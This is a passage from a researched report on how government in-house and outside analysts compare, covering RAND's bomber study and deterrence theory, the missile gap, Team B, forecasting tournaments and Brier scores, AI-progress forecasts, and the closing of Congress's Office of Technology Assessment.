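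The disagreement about money shows a weakness in the study. The team compared what each system could do with a fixed budget or what it would cost to do a fixed job, but an Air Force general could reasonably treat the budget as something to argue for. Even when outside analysts are better at the arithmetic, they may know less than their client about which limits can be changed.

Later accounts have obscured what the team recommended. Builder wrote in 1996 that the team's solution would have made the Air Force rely more on long-range bombers and aerial refuelling. That is close to what the Air Force did, but the 1954 report preferred a very different approach. Some readers also thought Wohlstetter opposed overseas bases, but in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, he replied to a general that he regarded them as "indispensable".

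The solution was also short-lived. Two months before the full report appeared, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) presented tentative findings on intercontinental missiles in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*. They thought that by the end of the decade the Soviet Union might have a missile that arrived with essentially no warning, which would make the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s useless.

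A follow-up study, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), found that the bomber force would still be highly vulnerable in 1960–61. It recommended about fifty measures, including better warning, spare airfields and shelters for aircraft, at a cost of about 5% of planned spending on Strategic Air Command and its defence. It also criticised official war games, in which American forces usually managed to strike back after a Soviet attack. The designers had assumed that warning would arrive and had not let the Soviet side try to avoid the radar.

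### From bomber bases to a theory of deterrence

The 1954 report was about aircraft, fuel and runways, and did not explicitly discuss how vulnerable bombers affected the chance of war. Four people associated with RAND did much of the work on that question, though the basic idea was older than RAND's research.

Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale, edited *The Absolute Weapon* in 1946. He argued that atomic bombs had changed the military's main purpose, which until then had been to win wars: "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." If no victory was worth the destruction of its own cities, a country had to persuade its enemies never to attack. Brodie later joined RAND, where he wrote about the need for weapons that would survive a first attack, but he had reached his central idea at Yale, before he worked for the Air Force. Arnold and other generals were also arguing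 in 1945 and 1946 that the United States needed a bomber force ready at all times, partly to prevent war.

In "The Delicate Balance of Terror", which appeared as a RAND paper in 1958 and in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in 1959, Wohlstetter showed that owning nuclear weapons is not enough to deter an attack, contrary to the common belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. Deterrence depends on the force that would be left after the enemy struck first, often called a second-strike force. A country that would lose 95% of its 2,000 bombers could retaliate with only 100, so it has a weaker deterrent than a country that would lose half of its 500 bombers and could retaliate with 250. RAND had already concluded in its 1956 study that a large but unprotected bomber force could encourage an attack, because the Soviet enemy "could win if and only if he struck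 first".

The economist Thomas Schelling asked how two countries could end up in a war neither wanted. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he described how each side's fear of being hit first can increase the other's. A householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar may shoot only because he thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and the burglar can reason the same way.

A simplified version of the argument uses a little arithmetic. Suppose that a country loses nothing if peace holds, *F* if it strikes first and *S* if its enemy does. It believes that the enemy will attack with probability *p* unless it strikes first. Waiting has an expected loss of *p* × *S*, so striking first looks better when

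*p > F ÷ S*.

If the enemy's weapons are easy to destroy, striking first prevents most of the retaliation, so the loss from striking first (*F*) is low. If *F* is 20 and the loss from being struck first (*S*) is 100, to use invented figures, a 20% suspicion of attack is enough to make striking first look sensible. If the enemy's weapons are well protected, *F* might be 90, and the country would have to be 90% sure that an attack was coming before striking first made sense. Each government knows that the other is making the same calculation, so suspicion on one side can raise suspicion on the other. A country may therefore be safer when its enemy's weapons are harder to destroy.

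Schelling also worked on threats that nobody would want to carry out. A government may not believe that its rival would deliberately start a nuclear war over a distant city, since that would be suicidal. But the rival can create some risk of events getting out of control, for example by sending troops into a crisis. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". He collected these ideas in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and his work on conflict and cooperation won him a share of the Nobel prize in economics in 2005.

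Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, thought that deterrence might fail and that the government should prepare for nuclear war. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he argued that some nuclear wars would be much worse than others and that civil defence could help a country survive and recover. He proposed putting essential industries in mines. Many readers found his manner flippant, and critics feared that planning to survive a nuclear war would make leaders more willing to risk one. Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute. According to one biographer, he had fallen out with RAND's management over civil defence.

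### McNamara brings the analysts into the Pentagon

Shortly before becoming Secretary of Defense in January 1961, Robert McNamara closely read *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, by the RAND economists Charles Hitch and Roland McKean. According to RAND's anniversary essays, the book led him to recruit Hitch and two other RAND analysts, Henry Rowen and Alain Enthoven, who were later joined by others.

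Hitch took charge of the Pentagon's budget, and Enthoven ran a new office for systems analysis, the method RAND had used in the bomber study. Systems analysts compare the cost and effect of complete ways of achieving an aim. Previously each service had largely drawn up its own plans, so it was difficult to compare Air Force missiles with Navy submarines as ways to retaliate after an attack. Hitch's new budget system grouped weapons by purpose, and Enthoven's staff advised McNamara on which to buy. In 1965 Systems Analysis became a separate office under its own assistant secretary.

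McNamara's new staff had spent years producing and criticising RAND reports, and they gave him an absorptive capacity that the reports alone could not have provided. The acknowledgements in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1959) give some idea of how they had learned. Wohlstetter and Rowen thanked more than thirty colleagues for criticism and advice, among them Hitch, Enthoven, Brodie and Schelling. The Pentagon hired a few members of that circle, but most of their critics stayed outside the department.

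RAND trained people who later strengthened the government's own capacity, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the hollowing-out claim. It also taught officials directly, for example in a course on space for 400 people from the Air Force and the Pentagon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. But the capacity that moved into government in 1961 went to the Secretary of Defense, although the Air Force had paid for much of the research that produced it. The Secretary's new staff used RAND's methods to question the Air Force's proposals, which strained relations between the Air Force and RAND. Johnson writes in a critical essay, *A Litany of Horrors*, that Collbohm lost his post as RAND's president in 1966 because of the disputes between the Air Force and McNamara.

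### The internal group that came to depend on a contractor

The Pentagon had tried to build its own analytic capacity more than a decade earlier. In 1948 Secretary of Defense James Forrestal set up the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group to advise the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, on which weapons worked best. Each service's analysts tended to favour its own weapons, and the new group was supposed to be neutral. It combined military officers with civilian scientists on the government payroll.

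The group struggled to recruit and keep good civilians because government pay was low and scientists had more freedom at a university or at RAND. In the mid-1950s the Pentagon asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for help. MIT and four other universities founded the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in 1956 to employ the researchers that the group needed. The officers stayed in the group, while IDA provided most of its civilian expertise. IDA continued to operate after the Pentagon closed the group in 1976.

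The group's shortage of staff came before the contract with IDA and was the reason for it, which is easy to miss when looking only at the group's later years. The contract may still have made the shortage worse, because once IDA could supply scientists, the Pentagon had less need to improve its own pay and working conditions. The Bureau of the Budget made a similar complaint about government contracting in general in 1962.

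Pay probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the evaluation group and McNamara's office. Hitch and Enthoven worked directly for a Secretary who used their analysis to settle the budget. The evaluation group served a committee of service chiefs, any of whom could lose funding if the group reached a clear answer. A talented analyst had good reason to prefer working for McNamara, even at the same salary.

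### Did the theory shape policy or justify it?

Historians disagree about how much RAND's ideas changed what the government did. Bruce Smith's *The RAND Corporation* (1966) gave an early and influential account of the bomber study, treating it as a case of outside advice that affected policy. *Science, Government, and the Case of RAND* describes Smith's broader question as why RAND had prospered by its own standards and satisfied its sponsors by theirs, which an organisation can do without giving correct advice.

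In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), the journalist Fred Kaplan used interviews and declassified papers to describe how a small group at RAND created a way of thinking about nuclear war that spread through the government. His account of the bomber study gives less support to the idea that officials do what analysts advise, because LeMay had his own plans and used the parts of RAND's work that suited them.

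Marc Trachtenberg's article "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89) uses government records from 1949 to 1954 to show that officials worried America's nuclear lead would not last, and that some discussed whether to fight the Soviet Union before it caught up. These officials thought hard about strategy without much help from RAND. Bruce Kuklick was more sceptical in *Blind Oracles* (2006), a history of American foreign policy intellectuals, arguing that their ideas mainly helped politicians justify decisions made for other reasons.

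The documents from the bomber study contain evidence both for and against RAND's influence on the Air Force's plans. Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that those plans already had many elements of their preferred system and were moving closer to it. They attributed the changes to the growing Soviet stock of atomic bombs. Other analysts were also studying the problem, and the Air Force's Air Defense Command completed a report on defending the United States against air attack in February 1953, a month before RAND's summary. This suggests that the Air Force might have changed course without RAND. But the RAND team had been at work since 1951 and had presented its findings widely by the time the 1954 report described the new plans, so the team may have caused some of the changes it reported.

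RAND probably made the Air Force take the vulnerability of its bases more seriously, and sooner. In 1956 the Secretary of the Air Force, Donald Quarles, told a Senate hearing about efforts to ensure that the service could absorb a first attack and strike back. The evidence that RAND determined the remedy is much weaker, because the Air Force chose air refuelling. The influence of the more abstract theory is even harder to trace. Officials could pick up Schelling's ideas from a book or a conversation, and a politician who uses the language of deterrence may have decided what to buy for other reasons.

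### One famous study among hundreds

The bomber study shows that outside analysts can find a serious problem that their client's planners have neglected. The conditions that seem to have helped include access to secret plans, several years to work and the freedom to change the question. The study cannot show how often governments get this benefit when they buy analysis.

Vick and Ashby found 264 RAND reports on attacking and defending air bases from 1951 to 2020, more than 50 of them from the 1950s. Only one is widely famous, but many of the others were technical studies that supported larger ones, so it would be unfair to count the rest as failures. James Digby, who worked at RAND for 40 years, thought this detailed work was a major reason officials believed RAND's broader recommendations. Only 95 of the 264 reports are public, so outsiders cannot work out how many gave bad advice or had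 no effect.

People also tend to forget the studies that the military did not act on. In 1950 RAND completed a huge comparison of possible bombers, led by the mathematician Edwin Paxson, which favoured cheap propeller-driven aircraft over the fast jets the Air Force wanted. The Air Force rejected it. In the 1960s RAND researchers began a long campaign for floating military bases, but the services never thoroughly evaluated the idea. Builder picked one example of unconventional thinking from each decade for the anniversary volume, and later events had made most of them look good.

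There is also no comparison group to show what a team inside the Air Force would have found with the same talent, time and freedom. Because the Soviet Union never attacked, nobody can check how many bombers would have survived. RAND's figures rested on forecasts of Soviet strength, and such forecasts could be badly wrong, as the supposed "missile gap" showed a few years later.

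## Direct comparisons of inside and outside analysts

In a few cases, government analysts and outsiders have answered the same question, and events later showed whose answer was closer. Two of the best known concern Soviet weapons, and several more come from forecasting contests. None isolates the effect of working outside government, because the outsiders usually differed from the officials in other ways too.

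### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. Newspapers and politicians called this supposed lead the "missile gap".

The Security Resources Panel, usually called the Gaither panel after its first head, reported to President Eisenhower in November 1957. More than ninety people took part. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, its steering committee included the president of the Brookings Institution, a McKinsey consultant and a scientist from Bell Laboratories. The panel warned that by 1959 Strategic Air Command might be almost completely vulnerable to Soviet ICBMs. It wanted the first American ICBM force to have 600 missiles instead of 80.

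The panel had no separate way of counting Soviet missiles, so it relied on the intelligence agencies for its assessment of Soviet strength. It complained that the country had "too few solid facts" on the subject. The agencies were largely guessing too. In December 1957 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The Soviet Union had four launchers in mid-1961.

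The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier mistake about bombers, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode. The official estimate had predicted 500 long-range Soviet bombers, partly because Air Force intelligence assumed that the factory built them in batches of ten. CIA economists, who knew how Soviet factories numbered their products, noticed that the bombers' tail numbers ended in 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 25 to 29. The factory was building in batches of five, so it was making about half as many bombers as the Air Force thought. The agencies dropped the bomber forecast but still assumed that the Soviet Union wanted a force large enough to destroy America's. In Kaplan's account, the Air Force kept the number and applied it to missiles.

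The people who caught the bomber mistake worked inside the government, but they had different training from the people they corrected, and that difference probably mattered more than who employed them.

By 1960 the agencies were openly disagreeing about missiles. In February they could still agree on a range of 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961, which appears in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. The forecasts for that date then moved apart:

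| Date of estimate | Army and Navy | CIA or main estimate | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 140 | 140–200 | 185 |
| August 1960 | About 50 | Between the services' figures | About 200 |
| June 1961 | "A few" | 50–100 | At least 120 |

The Army and Navy came closest to the true figure of four, and the Air Force was furthest from it. All three had money at stake. A large Soviet missile force was an argument for more American bombers and missiles, which would mostly go to the Air Force, while the other two services were competing for the same budget. The Army and Navy may have been better analysts, or they may have come closer only because their bias favoured a low estimate.

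The CIA also consulted outsiders, about 40 of them in 1958 and 1959. The most important group was the Hyland panel, whose members came from missile companies, laboratories and the military's own missile programmes. By August 1959 the Soviet Union had carried out only 15 of the 20 to 30 ICBM tests the panel had expected by then, and the panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort. The official estimates adopted this conclusion, which was a real improvement. But the panel still thought that the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962, far more than the 38 launchers it had in the middle of that year.

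Two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, found a clue that the numbers were far too high. They asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles, and Inlow worked out that a force of 500 could require as many as 500,000 construction workers. Nobody had seen any sign of these workers, but U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. The Air Force argued that the missiles were in the parts the planes had missed.

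Satellites settled the question of how many missile launchers the Soviet Union had. The first successful mission, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, also reported that Soviet boasts about missiles were a bluff. In September 1961 the official estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Hyland panel reviewed the same evidence and concluded there were no more than 25.

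Inside and outside analysts relied on the same evidence, so both were wrong at first and both were later roughly right. An outside panel that uses the government's figures cannot serve as a check on them. Some of the Gaither panel's advice was still sound. For example, getting bombers into the air faster made sense against a surprise attack by Soviet bombers, however many missiles the Soviets had.

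### Team B

By the mid-1970s critics were making the opposite complaint, that official estimates understated the Soviet threat. The Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in ICBMs, and Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's bomber study, argued in 1974 that American officials had underestimated the build-up for years. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, made up mostly of private citizens, also thought the estimates too mild, and in 1975 it proposed that outsiders rework them. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

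The outsiders, Team B, worked in three panels and had access to the same secret data as the government's analysts, Team A. Two panels studied technical subjects, the accuracy of Soviet missiles and defence against low-flying aircraft. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. It described its task as finding out "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates allowed (National Institute for Public Policy, *From the Archives*, 2025). Its members had been chosen because they already held roughly that view.

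The fullest early review is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). The committee approved of outside criticism in principle and thought the technical panels had been useful. It considered the outcome of the Pipes panel "predetermined" because the members represented only one segment of opinion. It also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. The committee did not try to judge which team was right about the Soviet Union.

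Later evidence strongly contradicted Team B's claims about particular weapons. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes the team's forecast that the Soviet Union would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235 by then. The bomber's range also mattered, because a longer range would have made it a strategic weapon subject to arms control. The Space Review recounts that CIA analysts generally argued for a shorter range than military officials did. Team B sided with the higher estimates, but later evidence favoured the lower ones.

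Team B found no evidence that the Soviet Union could detect American submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed a system that could, without American intelligence noticing. No such system ever came to light. The Air Force had reasoned in much the same way about missile sites in 1960. In both cases, the lack of evidence barely weakened the analysts' belief.

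Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst and diplomat, reviewed the declassified record in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* and concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong. Even the technical work may have been less helpful than the Senate committee thought. The accuracy panel argued that Soviet missiles were more accurate than officially estimated, but in 1985 the CIA lowered its estimate of the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the most important of those missiles.

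Team A's record was better than Team B's, but not good. The Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* draws on the historian Anne Hessing Cahn, who found that Soviet military production was beginning to stagnate just as Team B was predicting rapid growth. Some of the CIA's estimates were also too high. Team B was right that the estimates of the previous decade had been too low, but wrongly assumed that they still were. Senator Malcolm Wallop pointed out that the official estimates had first said the Soviet Union would not try to match America's missile numbers, and later that it was unlikely to exceed them by much.

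### Choosing analysts for their views

Two senators on the committee defended the selection. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that an experiment meant to find out why past estimates had gone wrong should use people who disagreed with them. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited analysts who had doubted the missile gap. Wallop wanted separate teams that each made the best possible case from the evidence. Senator Gary Hart thought the experiment was camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Pulcini notes in *Breaking the ONE* that most later scholars have also read it as political.

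Moynihan's argument works if the reader treats the result as the case for one side. A panel of hawks can find the best arguments for a hawkish conclusion, but their reaching it is little evidence that it is true. The board set up only one such panel. If it had recruited a second group who thought the estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, officials could have compared the two, and might have heard about the slowdown in Soviet production sooner.

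Team B's defenders also said it had asked a better question. Pipes and his colleagues thought the official analysts counted weapons and interpreted them through American ideas about deterrence, whereas Soviet officers wrote about fighting and winning a nuclear war. Even the Senate committee agreed that the official discussion of Soviet objectives was too brief to be useful. On this view, a wrong forecast about bombers doesn't show that Team B misread Soviet intentions.

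This is partly fair, since Soviet military writers did discuss victory. But generals in most countries plan to win, and it doesn't follow that political leaders think they can. Team B also cited an eighteenth-century Russian work as the "science of conquest", but the Los Angeles Times (1993) carried an objection that the phrase means the "science of winning". More importantly, if Soviet leaders had been determined to gain superiority at almost any cost, they should have kept increasing production, and they did not.

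### Forecasting contests and the Brier score

Two famous disputes about one country are a small sample, but from 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded a forecasting contest with hundreds of questions. Five research teams from universities and industry competed, as some of the researchers explain in Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. Participants estimated the probability of events such as a government falling or a country leaving the euro by a set date, and could change their forecasts as news came in.

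The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some of them to training or teams. It called the most accurate 2% or so "superforecasters". Its algorithms averaged the individual forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the average closer to 0% or 100%.

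IARPA used the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the forecast probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which comes to

*2(p − o)²*.

A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident but wrong one scores 2, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. Suppose a question about a ceasefire is open for ten days. A forecaster says 60% for the first six days and 90% for the last four, and the ceasefire happens. Each of the first six days scores 2 × 0.4² = 0.32, and each of the last four scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. The average over the ten days is 0.2. Because every day counts towards the average, forecasters do better if they move towards the right answer early.

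The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect a score of 0.42 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.5 by exaggerating to 90%.

### Where the 30% claim came from

In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the project's best forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret data. The claim spread after an NPR report the following spring. The *Washington Times* (2014), for example, reported that the top 1% of forecasters were 30% more accurate than people with classified information.

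AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a narrower description from Tetlock himself, who said that the project had beaten "a prediction market inside the intelligence community" by 25% or 30%. The percentage appears to refer to the Brier score. An average score of 0.21 instead of 0.30 would be a 30% improvement, but would not mean that the forecasters were right 30% more often.

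In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. The intelligence agencies ran one for their own staff on a classified network. Goldstein and colleagues compared it with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that both answered, and found that the project's best method had a Brier score, a measure of forecast error, about 35% lower. Oliver noted in a correction to a later review that this method used forecasts from thousands of volunteers, only a fraction of whom were superforecasters.

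That review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, calls the popular version of the claim a misconception. The two sides differed in how they combined forecasts as well as in who made them, and the project's algorithm tends to do better than a market. Tetlock supported this explanation when he added that the superforecasters were beating the project's own market of outside volunteers by about the same margin. If he is right, that market was about as accurate as the market of analysts with secret data, and much of the 30% came from the method of combining forecasts.

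The rough equality suggests that secret data gave analysts little advantage on questions of this kind, though whoever chose the questions may have avoided those where secrets mattered most. The result also does not show how volunteers compare with the analysis that policymakers normally read, because the officials who took part traded in the market only as a sideline.

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared forecasts in intelligence reports with those of an internal prediction market. The reports seldom give numbers, so the researchers had analysts read them and estimate the probabilities that the wording implied. The market was more accurate than those estimates, and reading the reports did not on average improve the readers' own forecasts. A published reply, *Too soon to tell*, argued that the evidence could not yet support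 a conclusion. One problem with the method is that a report may score badly because a reader misunderstood what its author meant by "likely".

Better data would require the agencies to measure their own accuracy. Friedman and Zeckhauser write in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the agencies do not do this systematically, so critics judge them by a handful of famous failures. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman report in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in the agencies resist measurement and would rather have experts review the work. Even good forecasts had few users. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) studied the internal market and the system that came out of the IARPA contest, and found that the agencies had struggled to build either into their regular analysis.

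### Forecasts of AI progress

Neither specialists nor skilled generalists predicted how fast AI would improve after 2022. In the summer and autumn of that year, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament about long-term risks to humanity. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

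Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. The four questions covered AI models' results on three tests, in competition mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts, and the date when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The experts did better, but a government that relied on either group would have expected much slower progress than occurred. Four questions are too few to rank the groups reliably, especially since anyone who underestimated AI in general would get all four wrong.

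The Forecasting Research Institute now puts questions to a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's members disagree widely. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a low median forecast for AI performance on one hard programming test in 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the problems. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panel members returned to a question they had first answered in summer 2025. By repeating questions, researchers can find out who changes their mind in the right direction, and how early.

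### Cosmic Bazaar and INFER

Britain has kept its main forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, inside government. It opened in April 2020 under the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose team is part of the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the body that writes assessments for ministers. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), its users were civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies. In the first year, about 1,300 of them made forecasts on subjects such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the extent of Arctic sea ice and the spread of covid.

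INFER, the American equivalent of Cosmic Bazaar, instead asked the public for forecasts on questions that mattered to US officials. It later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In 2023 the two platforms agreed to put identical questions about science and technology to their forecasters (INFER, 2023). Cosmic Bazaar had about 2,000 forecasters by then.

This design is fairer than the comparison behind the 30% claim, because both groups answer the same questions at the same time and the organisers can combine the forecasts in the same way. It would still not isolate the effect of working in government, because people who forecast for a public website in their spare time are unusually keen on forecasting, and some have years of practice.

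The British platform also relies partly on outside companies. An American company wrote the original software, and in August 2024 the Cabinet Office was looking for a supplier to provide and manage a crowd forecasting platform (Cabinet Office, 2024). The forecasters, however, are government officials. They find out how often they are wrong, which should make them better judges of other people's forecasts.

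### Questions that nobody can score

A forecasting contest needs questions with clear answers that arrive fairly soon. Some critics go further and doubt that anyone can sensibly give a probability to a unique event, such as a particular war. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite the reply that every event is unique in some respects, and they show that forecasts of such events can become more accurate. This answers the objection for events that either happen or don't happen by a set date.

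Most strategic theory is about what would happen under different conditions, which nobody can observe. For example, Schelling's claim that vulnerable weapons make war more likely depends on what would have happened if the weapons had been better protected. Policy questions have the same problem. An official deciding whether to restrict chip exports wants to know how China would behave with and without the restrictions, but only one of those futures will occur.

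Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to score even when the outcome is clear. If one forecaster puts the chance of a nuclear attack next year at 1% and another at 0.1%, the tenfold difference matters a lot to anyone planning a defence budget. But if no attack happens, their Brier scores differ by only about 0.0002. Moving from 60% to 61% on an ordinary question that resolves "yes" improves a score by about 80 times as much.

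Contestants also have to answer the question they are given, whereas the most valuable thing RAND's researchers did in the bomber study was to change the question. A tournament on the original question would have rewarded whoever best predicted which base sites the Air Force would choose.

Analysts can sometimes turn part of a theory into testable questions. Team B did this, perhaps without meaning to, when it predicted how many bombers a Soviet Union seeking military superiority would build. The forecast was wrong, but it did not settle the argument about Soviet intentions, because a defender of the theory can always say that Soviet leaders wanted superiority but ran out of money.

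## Before and after: what followed when internal offices were cut

Looking at what happens when a government cuts its own analysts is a more direct way to find out what they contribute. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, and the Pentagon cut two of its own offices in 2025. Such cuts can serve as natural experiments, which are events that researchers did not arrange but can use to compare before with after. These three are rough experiments because the people who ordered the cuts already thought the offices did poor or unnecessary work, and because each cut changed several things at once.

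The offices also did different kinds of work. The Office of Net Assessment specialised in strategic analysis. OTA did some strategic analysis, but also studied health, energy and many other subjects. The testing office checks whether weapons work, which is not strategic analysis, but its cut is the only one of the three that government auditors have examined closely.

| | Office of Technology Assessment | Office of Net Assessment | Operational testing office |
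|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Congress | Secretary of Defense | Secretary of Defense and Congress |
| Staff before the cut | Up to 143 employees | About a dozen | 126 authorised civilian posts |
| Yearly cost | $21.3 million | $10–20 million | About $377 million |
| Outside help | Contractors and advisory panels | Contractors who wrote many of its studies | IDA, which supplied analysts and held the test data |
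| The cut | Congress ended its funding in 1995 | The Pentagon ordered it closed in March 2025 | The Pentagon reduced it to 30 civilian posts in May 2025 |

### How the Office of Technology Assessment used outsiders

In the early 1960s members of Congress complained that they had to judge expensive technical programmes with little expert help of their own. Senator Edward Bartlett said in 1963 that committees often relied on the scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, largely to fix this. OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Some dealt with nuclear strategy, including *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) and a 1981 study of where to base the MX missile.

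A study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee. OTA's board, which had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, could also ask for one, as could the director after consulting the board. The staff defined the questions and assembled an advisory panel of outside experts and interested groups for that study. Contractors wrote papers on particular points. The staff wrote the final report, which did not need the panel's agreement. OTA set out options for Congress but did not recommend one.

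This method let a small office cover many subjects. Congress capped OTA at 143 employees from FY1985, and its managers considered contractors essential for authoritative work on new fields. A House subcommittee that examined the office in 1977 and 1978 wanted it to keep relying heavily on outside professionals. OTA's permanent staff knew Congress well and knew enough science to use the outsiders' work, which is close to the combination that Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity favours.

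### The case for closing it

Critics said OTA was too slow. A full assessment commonly took a year and a half or more, and a Congress lasts only two years. Staff could brief committees and testify while a report was still in progress, but this helped the committees that had requested the work more than others. Slowness also matters less for subjects that recur every few years, such as missile defence.

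The charge of bias is harder to assess. Some critics thought that OTA served only a narrow group in Congress, and many Republicans came to see it as hostile. One well-known dispute concerned President Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. In 1984 OTA published a background paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, who thought the prospect of a perfect or nearly perfect defence too remote to base policy on. Pentagon officials wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA had outside experts review it and stood by it.

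Four decades later the United States still had no such defence, so Carter's paper is a good example of an unwelcome finding that held up. One paper does not show that the other 750 documents were sound. The evenly divided board gave some protection against partisan work, since members of either party could object to a study. But the board could approve a fair-sounding question and still get a slanted answer, which its members could not easily spot because they were not experts.

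The main argument against OTA in 1995 was that others already did its work or could do it. Republicans had just won both houses of Congress and promised a smaller government. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay from the time, records the Senate Republican Policy Committee's view that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties. Other critics suggested GAO, the National Academies or universities. Opponents had made the same complaint before OTA existed, and in 1979 the senator in charge of its budget said colleagues kept raising it with him.

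### What the National Academies and GAO took over

Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 but never repealed the 1972 act that created it, so it could revive the office by restoring its funding. The years since are a fair test of the claim that other organisations could do its work.

The National Academies could already study technical questions for Congress. They are private non-profit bodies that appoint committees of volunteer experts, whose joint reports usually recommend a course of action. Committee members often know a subject better than OTA's staff did, but each committee disbands when it finishes, so Congress keeps no one who remembers the work. An executive agency also often pays for a study that Congress has ordered, and that agency may run the programme being examined. Bartlett had complained about a similar dependence.

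Congress began directing GAO to build up technology assessment in FY2002, about six years after OTA closed. GAO completed 16 assessments by the end of 2019, less than one a year, while OTA had produced more than 30 documents a year. The comparison exaggerates the drop because OTA's total includes short papers and workshop proceedings. Even so, a reduction this large is hard to reconcile with the claim that others were already doing the work.

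In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. *The Return of Science and Technology Assessment for Congress*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, put the team's staff at 94, at least 61 of whom had advanced degrees in science, engineering or mathematics. GAO has these experts review its work from the first discussion with Congress to the outside review of the draft. The team also audits federal science programmes, so its size overstates how much of OTA it replaced.

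Congress took more than twenty years to rebuild a good part of its capacity. It did not recreate OTA's board, whose twelve members had a reason to read the office's reports and explain them to colleagues. Losing the board may have been as serious as losing the staff, because a report has little effect if no legislator understands it well enough to use it in a debate.

Low demand for OTA's return, which a defender of the closure could cite, is weak evidence that the loss was small. Cohen and Levinthal's idea of lockout implies that an organisation without expertise may not notice what it is missing. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to restart OTA, but the final spending act left the money out. In the same year the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked to study its need for scientific advice, proposed strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead.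 It did not evaluate bringing OTA back, because Congress had already been building up GAO.

It is also impossible to tell how much worse laws became, if they did. The House cut its committee staff by about a third in 1995, and Congress also cut GAO's budget. Any later decline in how Congress handled technology could have come from those cuts or from the growing hostility between the parties.

### The Office of Net Assessment and its contractors

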